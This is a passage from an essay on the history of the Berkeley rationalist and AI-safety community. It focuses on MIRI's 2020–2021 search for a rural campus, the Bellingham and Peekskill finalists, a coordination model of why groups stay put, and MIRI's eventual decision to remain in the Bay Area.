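Ten of the twelve came after OpenAI, so the rival explanation is possible for most of them. It is weak for the four that came in 2016 and 2017, when OpenAI was a small nonprofit research laboratory. The founders' earlier jobs and friendships better explain three of those moves. Only 80,000 Hours, which sent people to employers such as OpenAI, might have come partly because of it.

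The explanation is much stronger for the last six. By 2021 a new safety organization could hire former OpenAI employees, or hope to influence what the AI companies did. METR's founder had worked at OpenAI. Lighthaven is the main exception, because the people who bought it had been in Berkeley for years.

Most of the evidence about individual recruits also concerns moves that happened too early for the companies to have caused them. An estimated 66 CFAR alumni had moved because of its workshops by June 2017, when OpenAI was eighteen months old. The older technology industry is harder to rule out as a cause. mingyuan, a MIRI employee who favored staying, conceded that Berkeley's organizations could always find new people because talented newcomers kept arriving for technology jobs and the university.

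Ties to MIRI's circle could still have influenced where the companies were founded, which would make the companies an indirect effect of the early institutions. Such ties did exist. By Mallaby's account, Musk met Hassabis because Thiel had invested in both of them. Musk told Hassabis that a colony on Mars would save humanity if something went wrong on Earth, and Hassabis replied that an AI could follow the colonists there. Musk decided he wanted to work on AI too, and he tried and failed to buy DeepMind. Altman then proposed a rival to Google, which became OpenAI. Hassabis had met Thiel through the Summit, so the Singularity Institute contributed indirectly to OpenAI's existence.

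On 29 June 2015 the Future of Life Institute held a dinner in San Francisco at which Tallinn, Russell and Ilya Sutskever spoke. Sutskever left Google later that year to become OpenAI's chief scientist. Timelines records that Dario Amodei, who became Anthropic's chief executive, listened in on a 2011 call between Holden Karnofsky and Tallinn about the Singularity Institute. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021.

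None of this helps explain why the companies chose San Francisco. Altman was running Y Combinator, a Bay Area firm that invests in start-ups, when he helped found OpenAI. Anthropic's founders stayed in the city where they had been working. Tallinn's investment does not explain the location either, since he lived in Estonia and had also invested in DeepMind. No founder of either company is known to have named MIRI or CFAR as a reason for the location.

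Venture capital may be a more ordinary explanation. When an interviewer asked Mallaby why Silicon Valley had done so much better than England, he pointed to venture capitalists, who carry ideas and money between people and so help them form new companies. OpenAI would probably have started in the Bay Area even if MIRI had been in Oxford. In that case, a good deal of AI safety work would still have come to the region by the early 2020s, though perhaps to San Francisco, where the companies were, rather than Berkeley.

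In 2020, Vaniver considered what would happen if MIRI left the Bay Area for Boston. He wrote that OpenAI would not follow it and that Open Philanthropy probably would not either. He thought the Bay Area community would most likely survive.

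## The attempt to leave Berkeley in 2020 and 2021

When Vaniver wondered what would happen if MIRI left for Boston, MIRI was already considering rural New Hampshire, a couple of hours' drive away. The pandemic had made moving easier than it had been for years. Work and school had gone online, tenants could get out of expensive leases, and people who stayed in Berkeley could not see most of their friends anyway. In September 2020 mingyuan wrote that most of the rationalist houses they knew had moved or dissolved. The Alignment Forum's wiki page on the Bay Area, last updated that month, carried a warning that its description of the community might be out of date because so many people had moved.

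In an ordinary year, an outsider can't tell whether someone stays in Berkeley for a lease, an office or friends. In 2020 leases and offices mattered much less, which makes this period the closest thing to a natural experiment on why people lived there. mingyuan thought that most of those who stayed did so because they had friends in Berkeley, hoped the others would come back, or did not know where else to go.

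The departures are hard to interpret because the pandemic also weakened the technology industry's ties to the region. In November, Fortune (2020) quoted Keith Rabois, an investor who was leaving, as saying that the supposed handicaps of moving out of California were "more psychological than real". He said searches for Bay Area rentals had fallen by about 30 percent. A rationalist programmer who left that year might have been giving up on the community, or might just have had an employer who now allowed people to work from anywhere.

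### MIRI's reasons for leaving

In October 2020 a MIRI employee replied to mingyuan's post that MIRI was very seriously considering a move, either to another country, most likely Canada, or to another part of the United States. It was mainly discussing the Toronto area, New Hampshire and other parts of the Northeast. MIRI had not decided and might well stay, but the employee advised readers not to choose where to live on the assumption that it would, which suggests that at least one person at MIRI thought its location still influenced where other people settled.

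MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy*, published on 21 December 2020, made the fullest case for leaving. Staff had been weighing a move for several years because of the housing crisis, other failures of local government, the local culture and the risk that things would get worse. The pandemic had then given them experience of working elsewhere. In March MIRI had largely moved its operations to more rural areas, where many of its researchers lived and worked together in quarantine groups. They reported "surprisingly large benefits" from the quiet and each other's company, and felt that they were noticing and correcting mistakes faster. Staff already knew that small research retreats produced an unusual number of good conversations, and they hoped to build a workplace where this happened every day.

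These reports are encouraging but hard to interpret. The researchers had moved to the countryside and started living with their colleagues at the same time, and they could have lived together in Berkeley. MIRI also admitted that much of a retreat's energy probably comes from its novelty. Its main example of faster progress was the decision to give up on the research program it had started in 2017, which its executive director, Nate Soares, said had "largely failed". Dropping a failing project early is useful, but it did not show that MIRI would find a better one in the countryside. MIRI also expected to spend about $600,000 more that year than its central estimate of $6.8 million, largely because of relocating staff and taking precautions against the virus.

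Others had similar complaints about Berkeley. In an October 2022 note, which he later published in *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, Oliver Habryka wrote that many people in AI alignment found it hard to think clearly in their social environment. Many had told him they thought better when they left Berkeley or spent less time with the core of the community. He did not know whether their work had also improved. Still, he had spent years building that community and had no obvious motive to exaggerate its faults.

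Some of the arguments for leaving were about ideas. A commenter under *Location Discussion Takeaways* thought mingyuan was wrong to treat local political pressure as a matter of personal safety. The commenter saw a greater danger in people keeping quiet about unpopular truths, because a group that does this can no longer reason well together. Another participant in the September discussion worried that in a movement with one hub, a bad idea or social norm can spread to everyone at once.

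Scott Alexander had more everyday complaints, including rents, fires, blackouts and taxes. If the happiness of existing rationalists were the only concern, he wrote, they should clearly live somewhere else. But he thought MIRI could more easily persuade a top programmer to move to the Bay Area than to Phoenix, and he was reluctant to separate the people who wanted a pleasant life from the organizations doing the work.

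### Thirty areas and two finalists

On 8 May 2021, MIRI wrote on LessWrong that it would very probably move and had a good chance of choosing a place within six weeks. Staff had spent hundreds of hours on the search and had narrowed long lists of candidates to about 30 areas, all in the United States, though they still welcomed suggestions of places abroad.

MIRI was looking for a campus with one or more buildings on at least 20 acres, ideally more than 50, where it could start work soon and build more later. Most of all, it wanted a place where researchers would think well, with quiet surroundings, safe walks and a calm local culture. The nearest town had to be affordable, walkable, low in crime and friendly to gay and transgender people, with stable taxes and politics. MIRI also wanted partners and friends to like the place and be able to find work there. It preferred locations close to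 the Bay Area.

Few properties met these requirements. MIRI had about 18 researchers and 10 other staff. Its Berkeley office had about 10,600 square feet, with another 3,400 for CFAR, LessWrong and community events, and it thought a campus with less than 5,000 square feet of buildings would very likely be too small. It liked Madison, Wisconsin, but found nothing suitable for sale there. Elsewhere, conservation agreements or farmland zoning prevented new construction, or a fine building stood on a small lot surrounded by neighbors. MIRI found promising campuses near only two places:

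| | Bellingham, Washington | Peekskill, New York |
|---|---|---|
| Population | About 90,000 | About 24,000 |
| Large city nearby | Seattle, 80 to 120 minutes by car | New York, 65 to 75 minutes by train |
| Campus | In a quiet forest with walking trails | Beside forested hills; quicker to set up |
| Other attractions | Lively town, mild weather, direct flights to Oakland, homes at about 40 percent of Berkeley's price per square foot | Easy access to New York's people and culture |
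| Drawbacks | Dark, cloudy winters; few jobs outside the service industry | Ticks that carry Lyme disease; fewer restaurants; higher state taxes |

MIRI was more interested in being near New York than near Seattle, and could imagine a new hub there, with a chain of rationalist communities along the railway line up the Hudson Valley.

Readers who knew the two areas were less enthusiastic. Former commuters pointed out that the train from Peekskill goes only as far as Grand Central Terminal, and that reaching a destination elsewhere in the city could take two hours or more. One person who expected to move with MIRI had severe seasonal depression and estimated about a 40 percent chance of leaving the Seattle area after a year or two.

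MIRI also liked Austin, Reno and the part of New Hampshire nearest Boston, but had found no campus in any of them. The employee who wrote the May notice gave a 50 percent chance of moving to Peekskill, Bellingham or somewhere similar, and a 50 percent chance of moving into ordinary offices in a city like Reno. This left no chance of staying in Berkeley, probably because the employee was assuming that MIRI would move, although the notice called a move only highly probable. Vaniver's estimate in November, which put the chance that MIRI would stay in the Bay Area at over 50 percent, was more accurate.

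### Who would have followed?

The first objection to both finalists was that they would make hiring harder. A reader who worked for Open Philanthropy, MIRI's main funder, but was speaking personally, thought both towns were too far from a major city. The reader expected people with working partners to be the most likely to turn down a job there, because the partner would need one too, but conceded that remote work might make this easier. Someone else complained that MIRI had said far too little in its public explanations about the harm to recruitment and to the rationalist community.

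mingyuan had raised the second problem the previous November. In *Location Discussion Takeaways*, mingyuan described going through a list of all the rationalists the household knew. Together, mingyuan and the housemates could think of only five who might follow MIRI to rural New Hampshire. Even if they knew only half of a community of about 400, five would be a tiny share. mingyuan also worried about what would happen to those who did go. In a place with nothing for rationalists except MIRI, a person who wanted to quit would have to give up job and neighbors together.

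The number five reflects rural New Hampshire's appeal more than MIRI's. One of mingyuan's readers was willing to join a move to Boston or the South Bay. In the May discussion, a reader who already liked New York and Austin estimated an 80 percent chance of moving to either if a hub began to form there, and a better than even chance of moving to MIRI's other favored locations if a community formed there. Another reader, who was about to choose a place to live, asked MIRI to hurry because its decision might affect that choice. These readers said directly that a hub could influence where they lived, but they were people interested enough to comment, and most of them wanted a community, which MIRI alone could not supply.

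Even people with close ties to MIRI might have stayed behind. Vaniver, who no longer worked there in 2020, said the concentration of people in the Bay Area made his research possible. He was not sure he would follow MIRI within a year or two if it left. He expected more than three-quarters of the local community to stay in the Bay Area or return to it.

MIRI's ties to other organizations also made leaving harder. Anna Salamon worked for both MIRI and CFAR, and CFAR handled much of LessWrong's administration. If MIRI left alone, Salamon would have had to choose between the two organizations or work for one of them remotely. If CFAR went too, LessWrong would have needed new administrators or a new city. These problems could have been solved, and all three organizations had just spent months working remotely. But a decision that MIRI could have made by itself in 2005 now involved two other organizations,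 and mingyuan thought it was obviously wrong to move those two away from the center of the community.

A shorter move would have avoided most of this. mingyuan suggested that researchers who wanted quiet could live in the suburbs or North Berkeley, and thought MIRI could probably move to the South Bay without much disruption. In May, a reader pointed to 16- to 30-acre lots for about $1 million in Orinda, just over the hills from Berkeley. Alexander had thought neighboring Moraga was as expensive and exposed to fire as Berkeley, and difficult for anyone without a car.

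There is some evidence that people make short moves more readily. *PSA*, a LessWrong post by a former San Francisco resident, says the city suffered the same brain drain as the East Coast. According to the post, San Francisco's rationalists kept leaving for Berkeley and Oakland, even more often than people farther away, because the move was easier.

### Why everyone may stay in a place that nobody prefers

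A group of friends can stay in a city for years even if they would all rather live somewhere else. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 friends live in Berkeley. Each values Berkeley itself at 10 points, a quieter town at 30, and each friend living in the same place at 1. Someone who stays in Berkeley gets 109 points, 10 for the city and 99 for friends, while someone who moves to the quieter town alone gets 30.

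| Number who move | Points for each person in Berkeley | Points for each person in the new town |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 109 | — |
| 1 | 108 | 30 |
| 41 | 68 | 70 |
| 81 | 28 | 110 |
| 100 | — | 129 |

If all 100 people moved, each would have 129 points instead of 109. But nobody has a reason to go first. If the rest stay, at least 81 people have to move together for the movers to be better off than before.

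Half that number could start the process. Once 41 people have moved, each has 70 points and would drop to 69 by returning. Each of the 59 people still in Berkeley has 68 points and would get 71 by following. If they all do, everyone ends up with 129. But the first 41 each give up 39 points while they wait, and they have to trust the others to come.

The 100 friends must also agree on a town. If they split evenly among three favorites, no town has 41 supporters. In the real discussion, readers recommended far more places than that, including Berlin, Manchester, Oulu in northern Finland and 2,200 acres of Wyoming. mingyuan made a spreadsheet to compare the options but could not fill in its nearly 1,500 cells alone.

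Alexander suggested a way to spare anyone from having to move first. The Free State Project had asked libertarians to pledge to move to one state, with nobody obliged to go until 20,000 had signed. It chose New Hampshire and reached 20,000 signatures. He thought rationalists could do the same, perhaps with a threshold of 50. He added that he was probably too attached to his own group house to take part.

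Some people left on their own. One LessWrong reader moved to Las Vegas and got a 50% larger apartment for about half the rent. Another, who had lived in Las Vegas for four years, had once tried to start a LessWrong meetup there, but nobody came. Two AI safety researchers in Reno offered their spare room for $400 a month. It was still available in September 2021, though they had not tried very hard to fill it.

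The example also suggests why the pandemic was an unusual opportunity to leave. When people can't see their friends, the points for friends temporarily disappear, and each person only compares 10 with 30. Everybody could then leave separately, without a pledge. But anyone who expects the others to come back has a reason to wait for them. Vaniver worried most that people would miss the chance to move together and find the next move harder to coordinate, while the Bay Area became steadily more hostile.

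A commenter on a later Effective Altruism Forum post, *Say nay to the Bay as the default*, argued that even if the movement's hub should have been on the East Coast, that did not mean someone starting an organization today should start it there, because the founder would lose the benefits of being near other organizations and especially funders. The commenter agreed that the existing hubs were largely historical accidents but asked how everyone was supposed to coordinate a move.

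MIRI was better placed to leave than an individual. Its staff made up only about 7 percent of the estimated community, far below the 41 percent in the example, but the example treats all friends alike. A researcher who moved with MIRI would have kept a job and the colleagues who mattered most to the work. That may be why MIRI came closer to leaving than the wider community did.

### Why MIRI stayed

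Blake Borgeson, the MIRI board member who had coordinated the search, announced on 28 June 2021 that MIRI would stay in the Bay Area unless a new reason to leave came up. Seven weeks earlier, MIRI had said it would very probably move. It changed its plan mainly because it had become less certain of its strategy. A campus would have required a large payment up front, based on a guess about what sort of organization MIRI would be in two or five years. MIRI also planned to experiment with relying less on its Berkeley office, and expected some staff to live and work elsewhere.

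The finalists had also become less attractive. Bellingham seemed too isolated, and its winters too dark. The area around Peekskill had some of the highest rates of Lyme disease in the country, and MIRI was still investigating the risk of long-term disability when it ended the search.

MIRI's caution about its strategy looks sensible in hindsight. It wanted a campus mainly so that about 18 researchers could think in peace, but from about 2022 it turned towards warning the public and influencing governments. A forest near the Canadian border would have suited that work less well.

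MIRI did not give attachment to Berkeley's rationalists as one of its main reasons for staying. It may still have played a part, since MIRI had considered its staff's friends and partners throughout the search, and Borgeson had read the objections and called them important. Taken at face value, the announcement weakens the case that the community kept MIRI in Berkeley, because MIRI had been prepared to leave most of its neighbors behind. It stayed largely because moving was expensive and its plans were unsettled, which is a simpler kind of path dependence. Staying let MIRI put off deciding what kind of organization it wanted to become, a decision it would have had to make before it could sensibly buy a campus.

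MIRI's reasons for staying in Berkeley reveal little about why others had come. A completed move would have been a much better test of the claim that MIRI anchored the community there. MIRI considered other locations for nine months and then stayed, so nobody learned whether the rest of the community would have followed it. The forecasts suggest that most would have remained. If so, Berkeley's community no longer depended on MIRI by 2020. Path dependence would produce that result once a group is large enough, but so would people having come for the technology industry or the university all along.

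### After the decision

Berkeley soon had more shared space for people working on AI risk than before the pandemic. In August 2021, less than two months after MIRI's announcement, the LessWrong team opened an office there. According to *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, 500 to 600 people used it in about a year and a half, including guests and partygoers. Rent, food and contractors cost about $110,000 a month. Three organizations, including AI Impacts, had their main office there. Many people clearly wanted to work in Berkeley, though nobody counted how many of the office's users had moved away in 2020 and come back.

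The team was also recruiting people to the city. Habryka (2021), in *The LessWrong Team is now Lightcone Infrastructure, come work with us!*, invited ideas for a campus of 1,000 people and offered new employees generous help with relocation. One of the jobs, building up the in-person community in the Bay Area, required being in Berkeley full-time. A commenter from New York wrote that a friend with a partner, a house and a family wanted to leave finance for AI safety but hesitated because every organization seemed to require a move to the Bay Area. The commenter asked Lightcone to open an office elsewhere, saying that New York and other cities were full of qualified people with nowhere to apply.

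A member of the team, whose job was to decide where to build, replied that they would love to. In five or ten years they hoped for a hub of perhaps 500 people in the Bay Area and smaller ones in several other cities. But they said starting elsewhere was a chicken-and-egg problem, because the Bay Area already had enough organizations to give a new office a foothold, while other cities first needed projects that could employ people.

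Lightcone closed the office on 24 March 2023, although it was still busy. Habryka had come to doubt that helping the effective altruism and AI safety communities grow was good for the world, especially after the collapse of FTX. He had planned to move the office to the Rose Garden Inn, but decided to close it instead. When the renovation was finished, Lightcone announced in *The Lighthaven Campus is open for bookings* that other groups could book the site for events.

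MIRI never bought a campus and was still in Berkeley in 2026. Its ties to CFAR had been one of the arguments against moving, but CFAR's staff now work mostly remotely.
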